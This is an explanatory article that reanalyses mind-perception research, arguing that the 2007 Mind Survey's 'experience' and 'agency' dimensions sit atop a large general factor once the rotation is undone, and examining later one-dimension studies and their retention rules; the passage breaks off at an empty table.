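# Evidence That People Attribute Mind Along a Single Dimension

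## What it means for mind to be judged on one dimension

Mind attribution, or mind perception, is judging that something has mental capacities, and to what degree. People routinely do this with one another, and also with pets, gods, companies, fetuses and phones. Psychologists who study it want to know how people make these judgments, not whether the dog or the chatbot really feels anything. The judgments can carry legal weight. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010), a review of the field, describes two examples from the United States. Standing Bear, a Native American, sued the government in 1879 to be recognized as a person and had to tell the court that he too felt pain. Supreme Court justices split five to four over whether corporations have minds to express.

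Most of the research uses questionnaires. A rater sees an entity (any person, animal, object, institution, god or machine) and reports how far it has some capacity, such as feeling hunger or exercising self-control. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, collected ratings of 26 entities from 975 US residents, on scales from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). Two of their questions concerned making plans and exercising self-control, and two concerned pain and pleasure. Some of the averages:

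| Entity | Planning and self-control | Pain and pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 93.72 | 96.93 |
| Jennie, a robotic puppy built for companionship | 21.85 | 16.87 |
| Lowest-rated of the 26 entities | 4.01 (a rock) | 3.64 (a plate) |

The entities fall in the same order in both columns. Studies usually find that an entity that scores high on one capacity tends to score high on the rest. This pattern is the basis for the idea that people judge a single thing, how much mind an entity has.

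In the same data, however, Jennie ranked last of the 14 AI systems on planning and self-control but first on pain and pleasure. Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored clearly higher than Jennie on planning and self-control (39.42) and clearly lower on pain and pleasure. Psychologists disagree about whether reversals like this one reflect a second dimension of mind or a minor irregularity in the first.

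### Agency and experience

The two columns correspond to agency and experience. Agency covers the capacities to plan, remember, control oneself and act, while experience covers the capacities to sense and feel. Both names come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an article in *Science* that analysed ratings of 18 capacities. Seven fell under agency: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Eleven fell under experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.

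Some of those placements are a little odd. Malle (2019) points out in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* that memory and emotion recognition are not obviously things an agent *does*, and that several capacities, including personality and consciousness, belonged almost equally to both groups. Still, the core of each group is clear, and the difference is easiest to see in entities that seem to have one without the other. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a news release about the 2007 study, gives the examples of an infant, which has feelings but is not accountable for its actions, and God, whom respondents saw as able to act but hardly able to feel. Dogs resemble the infant in this respect, and robots are a weak version of the God case, with moderate agency and little experience.

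### One dimension, two, or more

In the older view, people judge things along a single dimension, as having more or less mind. Gray and colleagues observed that this had "generally been assumed" and that researchers had not examined the assumption. They concluded that there were two dimensions, and Harvard University announced that the finding overturned the traditional view.

Two dimensions then became the standard view. Waytz and colleagues saw the same division in related research, such as work on how people judge each other by warmth, which they matched to experience, and competence, which they matched to agency. Banks and Li (2026) still use the two dimensions in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* to measure what people think of an AI companion, though they acknowledge rival schemes with three.

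The idea of a single dimension has since returned, now with supporting data. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran four studies with 40 or more entities each and concluded that one dimension fits best. Their scale runs from "no mind", which includes chairs, rocks and dead people, to "highly developed mind", which includes adult humans and the raters themselves. They also list several earlier papers that had already treated mind as one scale.

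Other researchers have found three dimensions. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) grouped mental capacities into body (hunger, pain), heart (guilt, pride, self-restraint) and mind (seeing, remembering, pursuing a goal). Malle's three were affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction, and under some conditions two of these split to make five. Kozak, Marsh and Wegner (2006) had earlier divided mind into emotion, intention and cognition, though Wegner co-wrote the paper arguing for two dimensions a year later. These three-part schemes overlap but group some capacities differently. For example, the 2006 scheme puts consciousness with memory and thought, while Weisman and colleagues put it with hunger and pain in the body group.

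The claim that people judge mind on one dimension is more restrictive than claims that they use several, so it is easier to contradict in principle. If people judge only how much mind an entity has, then ranking entities by their perceived capacity for hunger should give the same order as ranking them by their perceived capacity for planning, apart from error. If people also use a second dimension, the two orders can differ systematically. Statistics are needed to decide when the rankings differ too much for one dimension to explain.

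### Correlations, components and rotation

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling straight line. If people mostly attribute the ability to plan and the ability to feel pain to the same entities, then the two abilities have a high positive correlation across entities.

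Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers usually standardise the scores for each capacity by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Each capacity then has a variance of 1, so eighteen capacities have a total variance of 18.

Principal component analysis summarizes many variables with a few new scores. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis* that each new score, or component, is a weighted sum of the original variables. The first component uses the weights that give it the largest possible variance. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. Each later component has the largest variance possible while staying uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue,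 and dividing it by the number of capacities gives the component's share of the total variance.

With only two capacities, we can do the whole calculation by hand. Let P be the standardised ratings of planning and F the standardised ratings of feeling pain, and let r be the positive correlation between them.

- The first component is the sum, (P + F)/√2. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2r)/2, which is 1 + r.
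- The second component is the difference, (P − F)/√2. Its variance is (1 + 1 − 2r)/2, which is 1 − r.

The same two directions, (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), appear in the statistics tutorial *Correlation Ellipses and Eigenvalues*. The eigenvalues add up to 2, the number of capacities, so the first component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance. With r = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the components explain 90% and 10% of the variance.

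These percentages depend on the number of capacities as well as on how strongly they correlate. With two capacities, the first component takes half the variance even when they are uncorrelated (r = 0). A share of 75% then corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5, so it is weaker evidence for one dimension than it may sound. The minimum share falls as capacities are added. If p capacities all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is r + (1 − r)/p, so eighteen capacities at r = 0.8 would give 81%, and eighteen unrelated ones under 6%.

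The sum P + F is a simple version of a general factor, a single dimension on which all capacities load (carry weight) in the same direction, so it can be read as "how much mind" an entity has. The difference P − F is a simple version of a contrast factor, a further dimension that contrasts agency capacities with experience capacities after the general factor is accounted for. Averaging all of an entity's ratings into a single score keeps the general factor and discards the contrast.

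Rotation is the last step, and probably the one most likely to mislead a casual reader of this literature. After choosing how many components to keep, researchers often rotate them until each lines up with a recognisable group of capacities. According to Jolliffe and Cadima, the rotated components together explain as much variance as before, but the variance is spread more evenly among them. In the example with r = 0.8, a rotation of 45 degrees gives one dimension dominated by planning and another dominated by pain, each explaining 50% of the variance. The 90–10 split before rotation and the 50–50 split after it describe the same data, so two dimensions of similar size after rotation are not evidence against a large general factor before it.

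### Ordering entities and grouping capacities

Suppose one child sorts a mouse, a dog and an elephant by weight, and another sorts them by lifespan. The two orders match, but this doesn't show that either child thinks weight and lifespan are the same sort of thing, or thinks that one causes the other.

Weisman and colleagues make essentially this complaint about the 2007 study. Each respondent compared characters on only one capacity, so a person who ranked them by joy never had to think about pain. The joy and pain rankings came out alike. This similarity is good evidence about how people order beings by their mental capacities, but much weaker evidence about which capacities people think belong together.

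To learn how people group capacities, Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate 40 of them, in most of their studies for a single entity. They began with a beetle and a robot because people disagree about both. If the raters who grant a robot pride also grant it guilt, people probably group pride and guilt together. This method produced three groups of capacities, body, heart and mind. When the same team repeated the 2007 procedure, however, they found agency and experience again, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the task and the analysis. The team guesses that people use both schemes, one to compare beings and the other to make sense of mental life.

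A between-entity correlation is calculated from each entity's average ratings and shows whether two capacities put entities in the same order, while a within-entity correlation is calculated across people who rate the same entity. Tzelios and colleagues averaged over participants before counting dimensions, so their result bears mainly on how people order entities. Someone could fully accept it and still believe that people sort capacities into three kinds.

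### Most of the variance and all of it

Even when considering only the ordering of entities, one dimension can explain most of the variance without being the only dimension. For example, Jolliffe and Cadima analysed nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from early mammals. The first component explained 78.8% of the variation and gave every measurement a weight of the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second explained 16.7% and contrasted a tooth's length with its height and width, so it represents an aspect of shape.

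Size is the best single number for describing these teeth, and using it alone loses fairly little information. But the teeth seem to come from two kinds of animal, and the shape component helped to separate them. One compact cluster probably belongs to the genus *Kuehneotherium*, and a broader group with different proportions to an unidentified relative. A common rule of thumb, which Jolliffe and Cadima call subjective, is to keep enough components to explain 70% of the variance. By that rule the fossil teeth have only one dimension, size, and the analysis would miss the second animal.

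The same thing can happen with minds. In the two-capacity example with r = 0.8, an infant might score half a standard deviation below average on planning and half a standard deviation above average on pain, while a machine has the reverse profile. Both would have exactly average single scores, so the component with nine tenths of the variance cannot tell them apart. They differ on the contrast factor, which has the other tenth, with the infant at −0.71 and the machine at +0.71. That factor has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2), so the gap between them is more than three standard deviations.

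People judge mind on one dimension only if the variation left after removing the general factor is noise, however large that factor is. The remaining variation should not show the same pattern when new people do the rating, and it should not help predict anything else, such as whom people blame or want to protect. Retention rules, which determine how many components to keep, can partly substitute for these checks, but they are most likely to give different answers when the second component is small, as in the 2007 survey, where it accounted for 8% of the variance. The opposite mistake is to treat a contrast as important because it recurs reliably, when it may be too slight to matter for most purposes.

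An early report on the body, heart and mind studies illustrates how a large general factor can coexist with smaller ones. In *Varieties of experience*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) had 431 people each rate one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. Raters credited the adult with every capacity and the stapler with none, and entities that far apart are bound to produce a strong general factor. Before rotation, the first factor explained 63% of the variance that the full model captured, and the next two explained 10% and 7%. Despite their size, these two are unlikely to be noise, because much the same three-part structure had already appeared in separate samples who rated only a beetle and a robot.

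## The general factor in the 2007 Mind Survey

The two-dimensional view of mind gets most of its standing from the 2007 survey, yet the general factor in that survey is even larger than the one in the 2016 study of 21 entities. Gray and colleagues did not call it a general factor. They reported that a dimension called Experience explained 88% of the variance and one called Agency explained 8%. The percentages are correct but belong to two other dimensions, which readers can recover from the loadings in the article's online supplement.

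### How the survey worked

The survey ran on a public website. Respondents first saw photographs and short descriptions of 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, the respondent, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that reacts to people with facial expressions and babbling. They then chose a survey. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, and six asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

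Each survey paired every character with every other, making 78 pairs. For each pair, someone who chose the hunger survey rated which character was more capable of feeling hungry, on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, or about 100 for each of the 24 topics.

As Gray and colleagues explain in the supplement, they then averaged each character's 12 comparisons over everyone who took a given survey. This left a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. They correlated the capacities across characters, ran a principal component analysis, kept the two components with eigenvalues above 1, and applied a varimax rotation. Varimax rotates the components to the angle at which each has some very high loadings and some very low ones, so that each component seems to belong to its own group of capacities.

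The survey's design rules out generous raters as the reason the hunger and planning rankings are similar. When the same people rate both capacities, a habit of giving high marks can make the ratings correlate, whatever those people think of the characters. In this survey, mostly different people rated each capacity, and they compared characters, so rating one higher meant rating another lower.

*The Development of Conceptual Representations of Mental Life* (Weisman, 2019), a doctoral dissertation, raises several objections to the procedure. Some character descriptions partly suggested the answers. Respondents read that the man in a vegetative state "does not appear to communicate with others" and that many people consider God the ultimate source of knowledge. Respondents also chose their own surveys, so people especially interested in morality may have chosen to rate it. Gray and colleagues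 had found no consistent demographic differences between people who chose different surveys, but demographics are only a rough measure of interests. The leading descriptions seem the more serious problem, though mainly for ratings of the characters they describe.

### Undoing the rotation

A loading is the correlation between a capacity and a component. Its square is the share of that capacity's variance that the component explains, so the squares summed over all 18 capacities give the total variance it explains. Of the figures below, Gray and colleagues reported only the two eigenvalues. The rest are calculated from their published loadings.

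The squared loadings add up to 8.73 for Experience and 8.57 for Agency, out of a total of 18. Each rotated dimension therefore accounts for about 48% of the variance, which is far from both 88% and 8%.

To get back to the unrotated components, multiply each capacity's Experience loading by its Agency loading and add up the products. For hunger the product is 0.97 × 0.15, or about 0.15, and for all 18 capacities the sum is 7.18. For unrotated components this sum is always zero, so the task is to turn the two axes until it vanishes. The required angle is 44.7 degrees. At 45 degrees, which is close enough for the arithmetic, the new loadings are simply the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2:

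- Squaring the sums and adding them up gives (8.73 + 8.57)/2 + 7.18, or 15.83.
- Squaring the differences and adding them up gives (8.73 + 8.57)/2 − 7.18, or 1.46 before rounding.

The published eigenvalues are 15.85 and 1.46. The first differs slightly from the value computed from the loadings because the loadings are rounded. The next table gives the results for some of the capacities, using the exact angle.

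| Capacity | Experience | Agency | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.80 | +0.58 |
| Fear | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.88 | +0.43 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 | +0.33 |
| Joy | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.42 |
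| Morality | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.81 | −0.56 |

The dimension that explains 88% of the variance is a general factor because all 18 capacities load on it in the same direction, from about 0.80 for hunger to nearly 1.00 for thought. The dimension that explains 8% has hunger and fear at one end and self-control and morality at the other.

The mislabelling is an easy mistake to make. Teaching notes from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln reproduce a typical software table, which lists the variance of each component before and after rotation in separate columns. In their example, the first component falls from 38% to 29% and the second rises from 21% to 26%. Anyone who copies the pre-rotation percentages and attaches the names of the rotated dimensions gets the same kind of mismatch as in the 2007 article.

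The choice of varimax also matters, because a general factor has high loadings on all the variables, a pattern varimax is designed to break up. According to the same notes, an older method, quartimax, tends to produce a general factor along with some smaller ones. Browne, in *Multivariate Behavioral Research*, describes varimax as less likely to produce a general factor. Gray and colleagues' approach was not unusual. Notes from East Carolina University suggest that researchers may combine principal components, the eigenvalue cut-off of 1 and varimax because these were the default settings in SPSS, a widely used statistics program.

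### How closely the two groups of capacities agree

Adding the product of two capacities' Experience loadings to the product of their Agency loadings gives a good estimate of their correlation across the 13 characters. For pain and planning, the estimated correlation is 0.83. Pain and planning are textbook examples of experience and agency, respectively, yet respondents put the characters in much the same order on both.

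The same arithmetic also gives the correlation between whole groups of capacities. If we ignored the components and took a plain average of each character's ratings on the 11 experience capacities, and another on the seven agency capacities, the two averages would correlate at about 0.89. Differences in average experience would then account for about four fifths of the variance in average agency across characters.

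The weakest correlation, between hunger and self-control, is about 0.32. That is positive but far from the shared ranking expected under a single dimension. Rater error is unlikely to explain the gap, because each set of averages comes from about 100 people.

Hunger, fear, self-control, morality and memory account for about 81% of the variance in the contrast. Desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment, joy, communication and thought together account for about 1%. This probably explains why some items had nearly equal loadings on Experience and Agency, which made them hard for Malle to place. In these data, consciousness and pride are close to pure measures of the general factor, and a 45-degree rotation splits any such measure evenly between the two new axes. Malle notes that personality, consciousness, pride and embarrassment again fell between Experience and Agency in later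 replications.

The result thus depended on which capacities the survey covered. Limiting it to those eight would have revealed almost nothing except the general factor, while limiting it to bodily needs and self-restraint would have revealed a much larger contrast.

### Why the scatter plot looks two-dimensional

Most readers know the survey from its scatter plot of Experience against Agency, which textbooks reproduce or describe. Ordinary adults score high on both axes, while Gray and colleagues found that respondents attributed some experience and very little agency to the man in a vegetative state. The other characters are spread between them, and a character's position on one axis appears to be a poor guide to its position on the other.

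That impression comes from the way the method constructs the scores. Before the rotation, each character has a score on the general factor (call it G) and another on the contrast (call it C). The two are uncorrelated, and the method rescales both to a variance of 1. Statistics notes from Carnegie Mellon University list this scaling among the traditional choices for factors. A rotation of 45 degrees then produces the plotted scores:

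- Experience = (G + C)/√2
- Agency = (G − C)/√2

The covariance of these two scores is half the variance of G minus half the variance of C. Both variances are 1, so the covariance is zero. It would be zero for any data, even if the general factor explained 99% of the variance. Software guides such as IBM's *Running a linear regression on factor component scores* recommend the procedure for turning related measurements into uncorrelated ones. Gray and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, which stretches or shifts each axis but leaves the correlation at zero.

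The rescaling also enlarges the contrast. In the ratings themselves, G has a variance of 15.83 and C a variance of 1.46, so the characters' standard deviation is about 3.3 times as large along the general factor as along the contrast. The plot shows the two spreads as equal. Before the final adjustment, a character one standard deviation above average on G alone sits as far from the centre of the plot as a character one standard deviation above average on C alone, although the first character's ratings are about 3.3 times as far from the average ratings.

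If the axes showed plain averages of the same answers, the characters would lie in a fairly narrow band from the bottom left to the top right.

The plot is still a reasonable way to display which characters have unusual profiles, much as a map of a long, thin country might stretch the east–west direction to fit the names of towns. But it cannot be evidence that people judge experience and agency independently, because the method would have shown them as independent in any case.

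### What the contrast captures

God is the clearest example of a character that a single score would misrepresent, because respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. The difference between agency and experience also helps explain why the characters respondents most wanted to punish for causing a death were not always the ones they would find most painful to harm.

It is harder to say how much the contrast depends on God. Across 13 characters, the squares of the standardised scores on any component add up to 12 (the number of characters minus one). A character 2.5 standard deviations from the average would contribute 6.25 of that, slightly more than half. God may or may not be that extreme. The supplement lists loadings for capacities but no averages for characters, so readers cannot use it to repeat the analysis without God.

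God's position also depends on who answers. About 70% of respondents identified as Christian. Those with a stronger belief in an afterlife gave God more agency than other respondents did, and gave less to the girl, the chimpanzee, the dog, the woman, the man, the infant and themselves. In paired comparisons, a higher score for God has to lower someone else's, so the lower scores are weak evidence of how these respondents saw the other characters and may reflect only their higher opinion of God.

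### Whether 13 characters are enough

In 2016, Weisman and colleagues objected that the analysis could hardly have found much more than one dimension, whatever people think about minds. The analysis used averages from more than 2,000 surveys, arranged in a table with only 13 rows and 18 columns. In the dissertation, Weisman notes that guidelines commonly ask for five or ten times as many rows as columns. Because one dimension accounted for 88% of the variance, Weisman doubts that the analysis detected any meaningful structure beyond it.

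Thirteen characters are too few to reveal a subtle third or fourth dimension, so the failure to find one means little. But the small number of characters does not explain the large general factor. Averages for 13 characters can produce at most 12 components, and the eigenvalues must add up to 18, the number of capacities, so they average at least 1.5. If the capacities were unrelated, several components would pass the cut-off of 1, which would suggest too many dimensions, and none would come close to the general factor's eigenvalue of 15.83.

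The same reasoning undermines the original argument for keeping the contrast. Gray and colleagues kept it because its eigenvalue exceeded 1, a threshold that is very easy to pass in a table of this shape. Its share of the variance left after removing the general factor is better evidence. The remaining 11 components share 2.17 units of variance, and the contrast accounts for 1.46 units, or about two thirds. If the remaining variance were noise, the largest component would probably account for roughly a quarter or a third.

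Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 survey twice with new people, as a supplement to the 2017 study in which they found body, heart and mind. The first replication used the same 13 characters and 18 capacities with 248 American adults recruited online. It replaced the leading descriptions of the characters with short labels such as "Charlie, family dog" and allowed each person to take part only once. The second replication, with 549 adults, kept the paired comparisons but used the 40 capacities from their own studies, to test whether a longer list would bring out body, heart and mind. It did not, and both replications produced dimensions close to experience and agency.

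They reported that the two dimensions explained 42% and 39% of the variance in the first replication, and 34% and 29% in the second. They noted that the roughly equal shares in the first differed from the original 88% and 8%. Most of this difference arises because their percentages describe rotated dimensions and the original ones describe unrotated dimensions. Undoing the rotation in their published loadings, by the same steps as before, gives a fair comparison.

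| Survey | Capacities | Raters per capacity | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 18 | about 100 | 15.8 (88%) | 1.5 (8%) |
| Weisman and colleagues, first replication | 18 | 10–17 | 13.4 (75%) | 1.2 (7%) |
| Weisman and colleagues, second replication | 40 | 7–22 | 25.0 (62%) | 2.8 (7%) |

The general factor accounts for 9 to 11 times as much variance as the contrast in all three surveys. Its share of the variance is lower in the replications, probably in part because far fewer people rated each capacity. Averages over a dozen people contain more error than averages over a hundred, and error in one capacity is mostly unrelated to error in the others, so it ends up in the smaller components. The longer list in the second replication may also have added capacities that fit the common ranking less well. Feeling calm, for example, loads at only about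 0.40 on the general factor.

In the first replication, the contrast explains about a quarter of the variance that remains after the general factor, and noise could easily produce a contrast of that size. But pain, hunger and fear are again at one end, with planning, memory, morality and self-control at the other, and the contrast loadings of the 18 capacities correlate at about 0.88 with those from 2007. Noise would have put the capacities in some unrelated order. In the second replication, tiredness, hunger and pain are at one end, with telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint at the other.

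The contrast reappeared when new people did the rating, which is one condition for a real second dimension. But both replications reused the original 13 characters, including God, the robot and the dead woman. The replications show that people agree about how these characters differ, and a different set of characters could make the contrast larger or smaller.

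## Laboratory studies in which everyone rates every entity

Tzelios and colleagues designed their four studies partly to test a wider range of entities. They note that most research on mind attribution has used few entities, in several cases ten or fewer, and that including too many or too few of one kind may distort the results. They also worried about designs in which each person rates only one entity or only one capacity. In their own studies, every participant rated every entity on every capacity.

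### Four studies with at least 40 entities

Psychology undergraduates took part in a laboratory for course credit. Most were women, and most were 19 or 20. They saw each entity as a short label with a line drawing, and were asked to treat the drawing as one example of a broad category. For each capacity, they then rated how capable the entity was, from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very Much").

Studies 1, 2a and 2b used 14 human entities, 12 animals and 14 other entities, including objects, natural forces, institutions, God, Google and Siri. Study 3 added an immigrant, a robber and an identity thief, because people sometimes dehumanise members of these groups.

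In all four studies, participants rated entities on remembering, exercising self-control, acting morally and feeling hunger. Studies 1, 2a and 2b also included pain and desire. Study 1 further included sensing the environment, perceiving one's surroundings and being aware of the passage of time. Study 3 replaced pain and desire with fear and pleasure, to test whether including emotions would change the number of dimensions.

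| Study | Students | Entities | Capacities | Total ratings | Order of rating | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 40 | 9 | 13,320 | One entity at a time | 84.78% |
| 2a | 39 | 40 | 6 | 9,360 | One entity at a time | 83.29% |
| 2b | 38 | 40 | 6 | 9,120 | One capacity at a time | 82.20% |
| 3 | 156 | 43 | 6 | 40,248 | One capacity at a time | 79.69% |

Tzelios and colleagues randomly assigned students to Study 2a or 2b, so the two studies together form a small experiment on rating order. Students who rate a dog on six capacities in a row may start giving it similar marks throughout, which would inflate the general factor. This is harder to do in the other order, where they rate all 40 entities on hunger before moving on to memory. The first component's share differed by only about one percentage point between the two groups, so this habit probably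 explains very little of the general factor. Students who give high marks to everything are not a problem either, because they raise all the entities equally and leave their order unchanged.

### From chair to human adult

Tzelios and colleagues published the order of all 43 entities in Study 3. They calculated each entity's score on the single dimension from each student's ratings, then averaged the scores across students.

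| Place, counting from the least mind | Entities, in order |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | Chair, rock, dead person, hurricane, fertilised egg, Siri, virus, bacteria, Google |
| 10–18 | Tree, nature, brain-dead person, fetus at six months, university, court, Red Cross, God, United Nations |
| 19–27 | Cockroach, fish, sparrow, mouse, someone with dementia, rabbit, whale, someone with a drug addiction, murderer |
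| 28–36 | Infant, elephant, cat, identity thief, gorilla, robber, dolphin, chimpanzee, dog |
| 37–43 | Elderly person, child, blind person, immigrant, teenager, the student doing the rating, human adult |

Much of this order is unsurprising, but every animal ranks above every entity that is neither human nor animal, so the cockroach ranks above both God and the United Nations. The choice of capacities may explain this. Three of the six were hunger, fear and pleasure, and respondents to the 2007 survey had rated God low on experience. Low ratings for these three would pull God towards the middle of the scale even if students gave God the highest ratings for memory, self-control and morality. Another possibility is that many of the students didn't believe in God.

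The murderer and the infant rank next to each other, presumably for different reasons. All three criminals rank below the dog, although a robber can surely remember things and feel hungry as well as any other adult. Students may have taken the question about acting morally to mean how well the entity behaves, rather than whether it can behave well.

Siri falls between a fertilised egg and a virus, and Google between bacteria and a tree. Tzelios and colleagues collected these ratings before Weisman and colleagues published the body, heart and mind studies in 2017, so the ratings are a poor guide to how people would rate current AI systems.

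### Nine methods and 500 samples

Tzelios and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on who happened to take part, to find out how many components the data support. For Study 3, they drew 156 students at random from the original 156, putting each one back after the draw, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They averaged the ratings over the students drawn, ran a principal component analysis, and applied nine methods for deciding how many components to keep. They repeated this 500 times for each study.

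In Studies 2b and 3, all nine methods found one dimension in most of the samples. In Studies 1 and 2a, eight methods found one dimension in every sample, and the ninth, which the software calls Ttest, disagreed:

| Study | One dimension | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 326 | 147 | 26 |
| 2a | 191 | 216 | 93 | 0 |
| 2b | 498 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 464 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The only other sizeable disagreement was in Study 2b, where a method called spectral found two dimensions in 158 of the 500 samples.

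There is good reason to discount Ttest. *Decomposing the Apoptosis Pathway Into Biologically Interpretable Principal Components* (Wang, Kornblau and Coombes, 2018) describes the software that Tzelios and colleagues used. Seven of the nine methods, including Ttest, are versions of the Auer–Gervini model. The model gradually strengthens a preference for fewer components, so the best-supported number of components falls in steps, eventually to zero. A long step means that the same number remains the best supported over a wide range of preference strengths. The model keeps the largest number of components that has a long step.

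The seven versions differ only in how they decide which steps are long. Ttest sorts the steps by length and looks for the first unusually large jump. If the few shortest steps are nearly equal in length, Ttest counts even a slight increase as a large jump and keeps too many components. Wang and colleagues found that Ttest's estimate was often far from the true number in simulated data. They wrote a corrected version, Ttest2, which found one dimension in all 2,000 bootstrap samples from the four mind studies.

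But the other eight methods are not independent of one another, because six of them share the Auer–Gervini model. Two of those six, Kmeans1 and Kmeans3, should differ only in tables with at least 55 objects. None of these studies had a table that large, and the two methods' counts are identical in all four studies.

The methods can also disagree far more than they did here. Wang and colleagues applied several to measurements of 33 proteins in 511 leukaemia patients. Two of the methods that Tzelios and colleagues used found one component, while two others found six and eight. Wang and colleagues chose six, mainly because the method that gave this answer had worked particularly well in simulations with few objects and many measurements of each. The near-unanimity of the mind studies looks less impressive considering what it would have taken for any of the methods to keep a second component.

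### What a second component would have needed

The broken-stick rule is the easiest to check by hand. Imagine breaking a stick at random into as many pieces as there are capacities. The pieces will be unequal just by chance, so a component has to explain more of the variance than the expected length of the corresponding piece. With p capacities, the expected length of the k-th longest piece, as a share of the stick, is

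(1/p) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/p).

For the second component with six capacities, the required share of variance is (1/6) × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or 24.2%. The next table compares this requirement with all the variance left over after the first component. It also shows the older rule of keeping components with eigenvalues above 1, which requires a share of at least 1/p.

| Data | Capacities | Left over by first component | Needed under broken stick | Needed for an eigenvalue of 1 |
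|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 9 | 15.2% | 20.3% | 11.1% |
| Study 2a | 6 | 16.7% | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| Study 2b | 6 | 17.8% | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| Study 3 | 6 | 20.3% | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| 2007 survey | 18 | 11.9% | 13.9% | 5.6% |

In all four laboratory studies, the first component left less variance unexplained than the broken-stick rule requires for a second component. The rule therefore could not have kept a second component even if it had explained all the remaining variance, and the 500 identical results per study only confirm that the first component is large. The rule would also have rejected the contrast factor in the 2007 survey, which explained 8% of the variance when the rule required 13.9%. Cangelosi and Goriely (2007) report in *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* that the broken-stick rule tends to find too few dimensions.

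Both sides of this debate have relied on the eigenvalue rule. Gray and colleagues kept two components because the second had an eigenvalue of 1.46, which is 8% of the variance across 18 capacities. With six capacities, the same share would give an eigenvalue of 0.49, below the rule's cutoff of 1. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract on the same research, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau mention second eigenvalues below 1 when explaining why a two-factor solution was unsatisfactory.

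That outcome was hard to avoid with so few capacities. In Study 2a, the second component would have needed almost exactly all of the variance left over after the general factor to reach an eigenvalue of 1. The contrast in the 2007 survey had about two thirds of the leftover variance. A contrast with the same share in the laboratory studies would have an eigenvalue between about 0.7 and 0.9, so the rule would reject it every time.

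Yet the same rule can keep far too many components when the variables are unrelated. Cangelosi and Goriely generated 300 rows of random numbers for nine variables and found four eigenvalues above 1. Malle warns that the rule keeps too many components when there are many variables, and prefers to compare the eigenvalues of the real data with those of shuffled data.

Even rnd-Lambda, the most accurate of the nine methods overall in Wang and colleagues' simulations, had almost no chance of finding a second dimension in these studies. It shuffles the ratings of each capacity separately among the entities, which destroys any correlation between capacities, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce. For six unrelated capacities and 40 entities, the second-largest eigenvalue is typically around 1.3. But in Study 3, all the eigenvalues after the general factor's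 add up to only 1.22, and in Studies 2a and 2b they add up to less. In Study 1 they add up to 1.37, below the chance level of about 1.5.

A better test would compare the second component with the components after it. The rnd-F method does this by dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the later ones and comparing that ratio with its value in shuffled data. A contrast that accounted for two thirds of the variance left after the first component would have a ratio of 2, compared with roughly 0.4 for six shuffled capacities.

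Tzelios and colleagues ran rnd-F but left its results out of the paper, along with those of three other methods, because Wang and colleagues had found that all four performed poorly. This reason is legitimate but not decisive. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier study ranked rnd-F among the most successful methods, and the smallest tables in their simulations were 24 by 100, much larger than a table of six capacities by 40 entities. The ratings and analysis scripts are public, so anyone can run rnd-F and check the results.

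The conference abstract gives a more direct clue about the leftover variance. When Tzelios and colleagues forced the analysis to produce two factors, the factors roughly matched agency and experience. If the leftover variance were only noise, the old division would have no particular reason to reappear with new raters and mostly new entities. The abstract describes the match only vaguely, and it describes the fit of the two-factor model as unsatisfactory. Even so, the result counts against the strict claim that people judge *only* how much mind an entity has, though not against the weaker claim that one dimension explains most of the differences among entities.

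### The same capacities in 2007

Comparing the percentages, about 80–85% in the laboratory and 88% in 2007, is misleading because the studies used different capacities. For a fairer comparison, we can use the published 2007 loadings to estimate how the six capacities in Study 3 correlate across the 13 characters, then recalculate the components from those six alone. The same method works for the six capacities in Studies 2a and 2b.

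| Capacities | General factor, 2007 characters | General factor, laboratory studies | Second eigenvalue, 2007 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
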